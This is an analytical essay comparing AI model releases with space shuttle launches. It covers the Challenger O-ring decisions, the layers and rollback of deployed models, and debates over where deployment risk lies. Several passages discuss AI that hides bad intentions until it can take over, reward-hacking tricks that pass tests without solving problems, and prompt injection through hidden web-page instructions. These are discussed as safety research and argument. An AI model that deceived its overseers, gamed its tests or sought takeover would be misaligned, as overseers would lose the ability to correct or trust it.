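# Are new AI model generations more like shuttle launches than software updates?

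## Shuttle flights and the ways a deployed AI model is changed

AI companies keep changing the models people already use, but only a few releases a year bring a large step in capability. Critics sometimes compare these companies with NASA in the years before it lost two shuttles. A common reply is that a company can correct or withdraw an AI model within hours, while nobody could call back a shuttle after liftoff. The strength of that reply depends on whether a new generation of models is more like a software update or a shuttle launch.

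### The shuttle's flight record

The space shuttle's winged spacecraft, the orbiter, rode into space on a large fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters and glided back to a runway. NASA's history page *Space Shuttle* counts 135 missions between April 1981 and July 2011, or about four and a half a year. Two missions ended in accidents that killed all seven astronauts aboard. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, on the 25th mission. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, after a piece of loose foam had damaged it. PBS (2003) counted that flight as the 113th, so there were 87 flights between the two accidents. NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* (2012) put the average cost of preparing and launching a mission at about $775 million in 2010.

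NASA had promised much more routine flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the promise to the early 1970s, when the agency justified the shuttle on economic grounds that assumed 50 missions a year. The fleet flew two missions in 1981, then three, four, five and, in 1985, nine, which remained the record for a calendar year. By then NASA had lowered its goal to 24 flights a year, to be reached by about 1990, and had scheduled 15 for 1986. Even nine flights a year strained the program. Planners had expected to prepare an orbiter for its next flight in ten working days, but by the end of 1985 the average was 67 days. After the Challenger accident the shuttles stayed on the ground for 32 months, and NASA cut its plans to at most 16 flights a year, according to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

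The shuttle's official status changed faster than the vehicle itself. On 4 July 1982, as the fourth test flight landed, President Reagan declared that the shuttle would be "fully operational" from the next flight on. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the declaration was rushed because NASA wanted approval for a space station, which it would not get while the shuttle still counted as experimental, and because a European rocket had begun to compete for commercial satellites. The two-man crews of the test flights had ejection seats, but NASA left the seats out of operational flights because they offered little protection during the climb and could not serve a larger crew.

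A faster schedule also left less time to learn from each flight. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA held the main readiness review for Challenger's last flight on 15 January 1986, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters four days later and found damage to the same kind of seal that later failed on Challenger.

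### How seal damage became acceptable

The boosters arrived in steel segments, which workers stacked on top of one another. At each joint, two thin rubber O-rings were meant to keep the burning gas inside. The secondary ring sat behind the primary ring as a backup, and a layer of putty shielded both. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to ever touch the rings.

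In 1977, before the first shuttle flight, Thiokol filled a booster case with pressurized water and found that the joint opened slightly, where the designers had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design as it was. Thiokol did not think the opening would matter much, and the design stayed the same.

According to the Presidential Commission, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second flight, in November 1981. On the boosters that NASA recovered, no later flight caused deeper damage to a primary ring in a joint between segments. Yet nobody reported the 1981 damage at the top-level review for the next flight or entered it in Marshall's system for tracking such problems.

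In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted test results showing that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal as pressure rose. They reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so an official at headquarters signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the secondary ring to work in all but the worst cases.

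Then the damage became common. After a flight in February 1984 came back with two eroded rings, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held its seal. NASA treated the 0.005-inch difference as a safety margin and kept flying, accepting a limited amount of a kind of damage that the design had ruled out.

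In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Gas got past a primary ring between two segments and left soot behind the ring, and for the first time a secondary ring showed the effects of heat. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The analysis ran to 18 pages at one level of review but was cut to a single chart for the top level, and the chart did not mention temperature.

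Three months later a primary ring in a booster's nozzle joint failed to seal at all. Gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and then eroded the ring behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a formal launch constraint, which meant the problem had to be addressed before each flight. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The explanation at the time was that a low-pressure leak test had missed a bad seal because the putty held the air in, so NASA raised the test pressure. But the higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, and gas could reach the rings through them. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 56% to 88%.

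On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching Challenger the next morning because the overnight temperature was forecast to fall to about 22°F. Bench tests from 1985 supported their case. A squeezed O-ring took 2.4 seconds to spring back against the metal at 75°F, and at 50°F it had not done so after ten minutes. Thiokol first advised in writing against any launch below 53°F, but its management reversed the advice while the engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about this dispute.

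The flight history also contained a warning against launching Challenger with its joints at about 31°F. The participants missed it that night because they compared only the flights that had suffered damage, which were scattered across the range of temperatures. When the undamaged flights are included, damage was clearly more common at low temperatures. It occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

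In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept a known fault because nothing has yet gone wrong. At each review of the O-rings, reviewers checked whether the new damage was within previous experience. That experience included the damage accepted at the last review, so the standard shifted gradually.

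People dispute how much blame NASA deserves for these decisions. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, compared them to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards because it had got away with the last flight. Vaughan rejected the comparison. In a passage in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan recalls setting out to study rule violations and finding "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". A waiver, for instance, was a formal procedure supported by analysis. Vaughan described an "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger" to Times Higher Education.

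The record partly supports both sides. Engineers produced tests and calculations before most of the acceptances, which fits Vaughan's reading. But NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the managers there apparently never learned of this one. The disagreement matters for prevention because stricter enforcement would have made little difference unless people were mostly breaking the rules.

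Writers on AI have applied the idea to both model releases and everyday use. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that each new model that causes no catastrophe makes it easier to release the next one without adequate testing. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, passes on Johann Rehberger's argument that companies let AI systems act on untrusted text, such as a web page with hidden instructions, and "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". That habit can grow over millions of small interactions, without any launch. Both sources argue by analogy, and neither shows how AI companies actually make decisions.

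### No way to stop a burning booster

Three features of shuttle flights matter for the comparison with AI. There were few flights, and each one put a lot at risk. NASA's managers and engineers disagreed widely about the odds of losing a shuttle, but a loss always meant losing a crew and one of four orbiters. A flight also could not be halted during its first two minutes.

A shuttle could survive the failure of one of its three main engines by returning to Florida, landing across the Atlantic or continuing to a lower orbit. But the Presidential Commission found that it had no way to detect that a booster was about to fail, or to get the crew away from it. Engineers had considered a device to cut a booster's thrust in flight. Early reviews suggested that an orbiter strong enough to survive the jolt would weigh an extra 19,600 pounds, and NASA dropped the idea in 1973, relying instead on the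 boosters not failing. The software did include an emergency separation that took about three seconds, but analysis showed that if the boosters were still firing, the orbiter would catch on its rear attachments and pitch violently.

Columbia fits this picture less well. Foam damaged the orbiter at launch, sixteen days before it broke up, so the harm was already done while the flight still seemed to be going normally.

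### The layers of a deployed model

A chatbot or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence) has several layers, and a company can change most of them separately. The central layer is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The other layers are text and software around the network, and altering them does not affect the weights.

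The table gives rough orders of magnitude for a large developer. Companies seldom publish exact figures.

| Layer | Time for one change | Rough cost | How the company reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Months | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more for the largest runs | Return to an older base model |
| Further training on the same base | Hours to weeks | Thousands to millions of dollars | Reload a saved copy of the earlier weights |
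| Reinforcement learning | Days to months | From thousands of dollars to sums of the same order as pretraining | Reload a saved copy of the earlier weights |
| System prompt | Minutes, or days with testing | Staff time | Restore the old text |
| Tools and surrounding software | Days to months | Staff time and running costs | Switch the feature off |
| Safety filters | Minutes for a setting, days or weeks for a new filter | Staff time and some training | Restore the old setting or filter |

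**Pretraining** is the first and usually the longest stage. The network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and each wrong prediction slightly changes its weights. A company may build several products on the resulting base model. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 38 leading language models and found that their training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020.

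Epoch AI also estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense. A developer who wants a model by a fixed date can start early and train for longer, but must then use older chips and methods. If better methods make each unit of computing three times as productive every year, and better hardware adds a factor of 1.35, the combined factor is about 4.05. The value of a run of T years is then proportional to T × 4.05^(−T), which is largest when T = 1/ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. Real progress comes in jumps, so the limit is approximate. But a company that finds a serious flaw in a new base model may need months to train a replacement.

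**Further training on the same base** is part of post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. In its simplest form, fine-tuning, staff collect examples of requests with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. This turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, takes on a certain tone and declines certain requests. A company can repeat the process on a finished product to make the model better at Japanese, say, or less prone to flattery. Because the training slightly adjusts a great many weights, the company cannot cleanly remove one lesson afterwards. It has to reload an earlier copy or train the model again to counteract the effect.

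**Reinforcement learning** (RL) is also post-training, but the model learns from its own attempts. For example, the model might write eight solutions to a programming problem that comes with automatic tests. If two pass, training adjusts the weights to make steps like those in the two successful attempts more likely. Over many problems, this can teach a model to work through long tasks that no human has written out as an example. The scoring needs care because training favours whatever earns a high score, including a trick that passes the tests without solving the problem. It is hard to judge how much a model has changed just from knowing that it underwent RL, since a small round may alter little beyond its manner while a large one can add new abilities.

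The **system prompt** is text that the company places before every conversation. It may include today's date and instructions on how long answers should be and which subjects call for caution. An edit takes effect as soon as the servers load the new text, and it can change the model's behaviour for every user at once without retraining.

**Tools and surrounding software** determine what the model can do beyond producing text. A search tool lets it read the web, a code tool lets it run programs, and a memory feature carries notes from one conversation to the next. Other software lets the model work in a loop for hours, sets how long it may reason, or decides which of several models receives a question. The same weights can therefore be a writing aid in one product and an agent with access to a company's files in another. Switching a tool off is quick, but it does not restore files an agent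 has deleted or recall emails it has sent.

**Safety filters** are usually separate, smaller models. One may read the user's request and another the answer. Each scores the text for a danger, such as help with weapons, and the software blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so companies adjust it as users complain or find new ways to evade the filters.

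Every change in the table is mechanically easy to reverse if the company has kept the old version, but how long a repair takes depends on where the fault is. A company can withdraw a bad system prompt and have a better one ready the same afternoon. If the fault is in the base model, going back means giving up the whole gain in capability until the company can train around the fault or replace the base model.

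### Releasing a change in steps

AI companies adopted a routine that web companies had developed for handling frequent changes. Continuous deployment means releasing many small changes, watching their effects and reversing the bad ones. Small changes make problems easier to trace, because if complaints rise an hour after a single edit, the engineers know where to look. In a staged release, the company gives a new version to a small group first and widens access step by step. Rollback means replacing the released version with the previous one, which can take minutes when the old version is still running on other servers.

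Imagine a service that handles ten million conversations a day. Its engineers rewrite the system prompt to make answers shorter and send the new prompt to 1% of users, or about 100,000 conversations a day if those users are typical. The new prompt also makes the model leave out an important warning about a medicine in one conversation out of 2,000, which happens about 50 times on the first day. The engineers compare this group with the other 99%, notice the difference and restore the old prompt. If they had sent the change to everyone, the model would have left out the warning about 5,000 times that day.

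If the fault instead occurred in one conversation in ten million, the small group would produce one case every hundred days on average, and the engineers would almost certainly widen the release before they saw any. At full scale, the fault would appear about once a day. Watching a small group works well for faults that are frequent and minor, where fifty bad answers are acceptable if they reveal the problem. It works much less well for a fault that is rare and very harmful, or one that does its harm long before anyone notices. A rollback also doesn't undo what users have already done with the answers.

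### What a version number leaves out

In much ordinary software, the version number shows what kind of change was made. Under one widespread convention, going from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2 means a repair, going to 2.5.0 means a new feature, and going to 3.0.0 means a change that may break programs built on the old version. AI companies share no such rule, and their names are partly a matter of marketing. A model with a new whole number can be built on an old base. One company may go from 5 to 5.1 after another round of reinforcement learning on the same base, while a competitor uses the same step for a newly pretrained model.

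Many changes to a deployed model come without a new version number. A company can rewrite the system prompt, add a tool and tighten a filter in one week, and users will still see the same model name. Some companies offer programmers a dated version whose weights stay fixed, but the filters and software around those weights may still change.

The distinction that matters for risk is therefore between updates and generation launches. An update is a change to a model already in use, such as another round of post-training or a new system prompt or filter. A generation launch is the first release of a model much more capable than its developer's previous one, often but not always on a new base model. To tell which has happened, an outsider needs the company to disclose what it changed or must test the old and new versions on the same tasks.

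## Three views of where the risk of deployment lies

The difference between an update and a generation launch matters for safety only if the two carry different risks, and people who write about AI deployment disagree about whether they do. Some think each release is a modest step whose faults show early enough for the company to fix most of them. Others think a few launches carry most of the danger, even if the updates between them go smoothly. Still others think the public launch is the wrong event to watch, because trouble can start inside the company before the launch or come from a change that nobody thought important.

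### Learning from each release

OpenAI has made the best-known case for gradual release. In its March 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do all the mental work a person can, to arrive in a single leap. On that view, the systems of the day were only practice, and it made sense to treat them with more caution than their abilities called for. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first declined to release for fear of misuse. The company now expects AGI to arrive as one more step in "a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

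The safety argument follows from that picture. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, its dangers will mostly resemble the last one's. People who use the current system will run into faults and misuses that staff would never have thought of in a laboratory, and the company can design the next system's safeguards around them. Meanwhile, users, firms and governments get time to adjust. Holding a system back would then reduce safety, because the company would know less when it built the next one. OpenAI calls this way of releasing systems "iterative deployment."

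An earlier post, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, recommended a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", so that people could work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". That condition matters because learning from mistakes is a good method only while the mistakes do little harm. OpenAI's 2025 post partly accepts this. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive for future systems", and allows that some future model's risks may be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case the company might limit the model to trusted users, or release things the AI had made instead of the AI itself.

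OpenAI has kept to this position as its default but leaves room for exceptions. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the chief executive, calls the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced and iterative deployment one of the most important things the company has figured out. But he also expects periods when AI developers will have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further.

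Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the 2025 post tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The objection is serious if early warnings tend to be ambiguous. NASA kept flying the shuttle for years while the evidence from its damaged O-rings was ambiguous.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the underlying assumption more carefully. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Part of the evidence is that large jumps have been rare in the history of technology. Progress could still be fast, however. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the inputs could grow very quickly, and capabilities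 could rise sharply in a short time while still rising smoothly relative to the inputs. This is a problem for iterative deployment, which needs time between one system and the next for people to notice faults and address them.

### Slow adoption and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor allow for sudden improvements in AI methods but expect the effects to spread over decades. Before a new ability changes much, firms have to build products around it, workers have to change their habits, and managers and regulators have to trust it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because benefits and risks come from putting AI to use, society has many points at which to intervene, and the speed of development matters less.

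Narayanan and Kapoor cite failures in medicine and elsewhere to explain why hospitals and other cautious users are slow to adopt complex models. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a health-records company. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no use for predicting sepsis in advance.

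Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI that might pursue the wrong goal. They argue that nobody would let a system make important decisions until it had proved reliable in less critical work. If a robot was asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them, its owners would shut it down and have it redesigned. A system might also behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave. They call such deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and expect better AI to help detect it.

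For harms that do get through, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They doubt that developers can train a model to refuse all misuse, because a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or from a criminal who wants an employee's password. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training are better defences against the criminal, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also want incident reporting, early-warning systems and help for defenders who adopt AI.

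Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) later concede, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. A hospital may take years to trust a new model, but a criminal can try it on the hospital's network the day it comes out. They do not expect a smooth transition by default, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. For deliberate misuse, then, their case depends almost wholly on resilience, which cannot yet be counted on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work for AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's efforts so far as underwhelming.

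### Why a few launches might carry most of the risk

The argument for concentrated risk rests on the premise that danger rises steeply with capability, so the same gain in capability adds more danger to a strong model than to a weak one. A model that writes fluent emails adds a little to what a fraudster can already do, but a model that can break into well-defended computers by itself gives everyone with access an ability that few people had before.

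OpenAI's safety framework has thresholds of roughly this kind. In September 2026 Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. In this one case, a new generation reached a danger threshold and the company treated its launch differently from a routine update.

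Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that danger depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, who both get the new tools. Programs that search software for flaws have outdone human experts in scale for years, and they became core tools of defence. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that in the early years of internet attacks the balance was briefly "completely upset", and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. If defenders need time to catch up after each large step, the danger is greatest just after the step, which fits fairly well with the idea that a few launches carry most of the risk.

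The argument also depends on capability reaching the public in steps. This is compatible with OpenAI's "series of systems", though the two may seem to conflict. Suppose a laboratory's best model improves by one point every week and the company launches a new generation every 26 weeks. The public then receives a 26-point improvement in a day, even though progress inside the laboratory was steady.

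The jumps in capability between generations may also be real. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) expects that on the current path the next few years will bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" compared with those since 2023. He describes the company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. If developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, watching the old one cannot have fully prepared them for it.

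The remaining premise is that practice on small changes does not prepare a company for large ones. A company that has edited its system prompt 200 times without harm has good evidence that it can make such edits safely. It has learned much less about how to contain a model that can break into protected networks, because none of the edits involved such a model.

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI on alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend), accepts part of this but rejects the conclusion. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak (2025) doubts that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after another 16 hours of training on 200,000 chips, since that would add little to the training before it. Barak agrees that things can change in a completely new training run at a larger scale, but expects developers to see the change happening if they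 keep measuring.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold. If danger grew only in proportion to capability, a long series of small improvements could add as much danger as one large launch. If capability reached users evenly over time, there would be no large launches to concentrate the risk. And if practice with ordinary updates carried over, a launch would be a bigger version of something the company already did well. If all three premises hold, most of the risk falls on a few days in the year, and a company's skill at fixing ordinary updates quickly is little evidence of how well it will handle those days.

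### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, hold the most extreme version of the worry about rehearsal. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Soares explain the reasoning in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

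Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into two periods, Before and After. In the period Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the period After, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers can survive failed experiments only Before, but their methods have to work After. They compare this to testing whether Bob, a co-worker, would be a safe dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there doesn't show what he would do with an army.

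Researchers could trick an AI into believing that it could take over and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI weak enough for people to fool. An AI that had built a real weapon or escape route, and understood it in detail, would be in a different situation. To predict what it would do, researchers would need a theory of how AI minds change as they grow stronger, and they could not safely test that theory on an AI that could really take over.

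Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, answered the 2022 essay within weeks. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) separates two claims that Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often conflates. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can build toy versions of alignment failures. They can set standards for how well they should understand a network's inner workings, and see that they do not yet meet them. They can even study deception before it becomes dangerous, by looking for AI systems that change their outward behaviour to seem better aligned than they are.

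Christiano also thinks developers will train their systems continuously as intelligence gradually increases, so no method has to keep working through one drastic jump from low intelligence to high. But Christiano argues that companies can probably make useful AI products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it until it is too late. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a smaller effect on the scientific one. The shuttle program's history is somewhat similar. NASA and its contractor had learned a good deal about the booster joints before 1986, but nothing compelled them to act on it while the shuttles kept returning safely.

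In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky (2026) denies ever having meant that people can learn nothing. The essay's examples are people who learned a lot and failed anyway. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992, after decades of spaceflight, and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on the ground had not reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky also argues that lending someone ten dollars will not tell you whether to trust them with a billion, because a thief can tell that only the billion is worth stealing.

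Barak gives the fullest reply to this picture, arguing that there will be many generations of Bob, each more capable and with more responsibility than the last. They may start with an intern's work, then manage teams, then perhaps run a real town. For disaster to come without warning, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds that very unlikely and expects a series of increasingly large failures, so if disaster does come, it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

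One commenter on Barak's review replies that even if the move from Before to After is gradual, methods must still carry over from one to the other. Another describes how the warnings could stop. Suppose that AI systems above some level of ability can reliably hide bad intentions, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only the systems below the first level, which may differ in important ways from those that are good at hiding. The developer would see failures early on, then none for a long time, and might mistake their absence for success.

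By 2026 the two sides had moved closer than their tone suggests. Several participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Irretrievability* agreed that there is a critical try and that earlier systems teach something about it. They disagreed about whether people will learn enough, and one of them objected that historical analogies cannot establish how much of what people learn from weak AI will apply to strong AI. That objection seems right, because the Mars Observer shows that a careful organization can learn a great deal and still miss the one thing that matters, but not how likely that is with AI.

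The more modest argument about launches does not depend on a takeover. A new model could do grave but survivable harm, and the company could learn from it too late to help the people harmed. The critical try also does not have to be a launch. Yudkowsky and Soares define the dangerous moment as the point when an AI is able to take over, and a company could be running such an AI before it released anything.

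### Risk away from the public launch

Some people therefore object to using public launches as the unit of risk. They argue that a model can do harm while only the company's own staff and software are using it, so part of the risk, perhaps the larger part, may come before the launch. They also argue that a list of major launches would leave out changes that the company regards as minor but that can have grave effects.

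Christiano gives a reason for the first part. He writes that if very powerful unaligned AI systems were running "on a server farm somewhere", humanity would have little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. His argument does not depend on whether the public has access to those systems. Pachocki likewise calls for mandatory safety bars for "continued development", whereas a rule about launches would apply only when the company was ready to sell.

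This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who locate risk in deployment rather than development. The conflict is partly verbal, because a company that lets a new model write its code and run its experiments has deployed that model internally. But its critics can argue that internal use may lack the constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on to slow deployment. The company doesn't need to win outside customers' trust or build a new product, and its engineers may start using the model as soon as it works.

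A case from spaceflight in Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the second part. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Engineers had designed the lander to receive new software by radio so that they could fix such problems. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage the battery better, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The launch had gone well, but this routine update ended the mission because it left the lander unable to receive a correction.

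### How the odds divide between updates and launches

Where most of the risk lies depends heavily on how likely each kind of release is to cause a serious failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 200 updates a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such a failure, and four generation launches, each with a 1 in 200 chance. The updates then add 200 × 0.00001 = 0.002 expected failures a year, and the launches add 4 × 0.005 = 0.02. Launches are 2% of releases (4 out of 204) but account for about 91% of expected failures (0.02 out of 0.022).

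If each update instead carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the launches stayed the same, the updates would add 0.02 expected failures a year, the same as the launches. In general, launches account for more than half of the expected failures when the risk of a launch, as a multiple of the risk of an update, is greater than the number of updates per launch. With 200 updates and four launches, that threshold is 50. A launch was 500 times as risky as an update in the original case and is exactly 50 times as risky in this one.

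A company could not easily tell whether its updates carried the higher or the lower risk. At 200 updates a year, it would have a serious failure on average once every 50 years at the higher risk and once every 500 years at the lower, so a few years without one would be consistent with either.

The company's labels also matter. Suppose five of the 200 updates are really large rounds of reinforcement learning that add major new abilities, and each carries the same 1 in 200 risk as a launch. The other 195 keep the original risk of 1 in 100,000.

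| Invented case | Expected failures a year from updates | Expected failures a year from launches | Launches' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update at 1 in 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 91% |
| Every update at 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |
| Five of the updates at 1 in 200 | 0.027 | 0.02 | 43% |

With the five large updates, nine releases still carry nearly all of the risk, so it is as concentrated as before. But more than half of the risk now comes from changes the company calls updates, which a review of only the official launches would miss.

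These sums count every failure as equally bad. If a failed launch did ten times as much harm on average as a failed update, launches would account for about 91% of the expected harm even when the two kinds of failure are equally common. The sums also leave out anything that happens before a release. Adding internal use would require estimating each model's risk for every week that staff and their agents work with it, and nobody has published figures good enough to do that.

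### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people could in principle check. One is how many large steps in capability a company takes in a year, and whether they coincide with the releases it announces as new generations. If most of the gain came in small updates, there would be no small set of launches to worry about. Another is how often updates go badly wrong, and how much harm they do compared with launches. With the invented counts above, launches would account for most of the failures only if a launch were more than 50 times as risky as an update.

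The case for iterative deployment also assumes that a company can withdraw or repair a new generation after people have come to depend on it, and that lessons from one generation hold for the next. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about how much of that learning carries over. Some of the harm may also happen before launch, depending on how much the company's staff and their AI agents do with a model by then.

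## How often large capability steps occur, and what training produces them

AI companies release models every few days, but the best score on a broad set of tests jumps only a few times a year. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) found in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* that the major laboratories had released about 20 models a month since November 2025. Over the same nine and a half months, new models that raised the top score on one capability index by three points or more came a median of about 3.5 months apart.

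The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and combines the results into a single score. Tunguz counts a release as a large step only if it beats every earlier model, from any company, by at least three points. At these rates, a year brings about 240 releases, of which three or four, or roughly one in 70, are large steps. If the other 69 all carried the same small risk, a large step would have to be about 70 times as risky as any one of them for large steps to account for most of the expected failures.

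That ratio is only a rough guide. Many of the 240 releases are cheap models that nobody expected to set a record. Google released four models in its inexpensive Flash line in under four months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Counting only flagship models would lower the ratio, and counting every new system prompt and safety filter would raise it, perhaps by a lot. The median is based on very little data, because only two or three gaps of that length fit in nine and a half months.

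### Counting steps one developer at a time

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also combines many benchmarks into one score, can serve as a check. The ten highest scores on a list from Epoch AI all belong to OpenAI models or Anthropic's Claude models released between March and September 2026. Where a company released two of these models on the same day, the table includes only the one with the higher score.

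| Release date (2026) | Developer | ECI score | Gain over the developer's own best on the list | Gain over the best from either company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | OpenAI | 159 | Starting point | Starting point |
| 23 April | OpenAI | 162 | 3 | 3 |
| 28 May | Anthropic | 158 | Starting point | None |
| 9 June | Anthropic | 163 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 July | OpenAI | 162 | None | None |
| 24 July | Anthropic | 162 | None | None |
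| 1 September | Anthropic | 164 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | 166 | 4 | 2 |

Under Tunguz's rule, only the April release counts as a large step after the starting point. But if each company is compared with its own earlier models, OpenAI took two large steps in these six months and Anthropic took at least one. The counts differ because the companies keep overtaking each other. OpenAI's September model was four points better than anything it had released before, but Anthropic had already released a model two points better than OpenAI's previous best.

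The better measure for safety is how far a new model goes beyond the company's own earlier models, because most of the company's experience with monitoring and safeguards comes from those. Tunguz's rule would count no step if a developer went from far behind to just short of the lead, even though its staff would be handling a model unlike any they had run before.

On this measure, all seven points that OpenAI gained between March and September came on two release dates, and five of Anthropic's six came on one. This supports the premise that capability reaches the public in steps. But the list covers only named models, so any gain from unannounced updates to an existing model would show up only at the next release.

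The count also depends heavily on the threshold. The two companies together set four new records in the six months after 5 March under a one-point rule, but none under a four-point rule. The scores are too imprecise to support a sharp threshold. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is more than twice as wide as a three-point step.

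A longer stretch of OpenAI's history gives a similar frequency. The company released at least seven models in 2025: o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives o3, released that April, a capability score of 149. If that score is on the same scale as Epoch AI's list, as it appears to be, OpenAI's models gained ten points between April 2025 and March 2026, enough for at most three steps of three points or more.

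### A new generation without a higher score

Judging by its date, the OpenAI model at the top of Epoch AI's list is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI introduced it in *GPT-6 Astra* as "a new generation of intelligence", and its four-point gain on the ECI fits that description. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, it scored 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two indexes also rank the September models in opposite orders, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 two points behind Astra on the ECI but five points ahead on the Artificial Analysis index.

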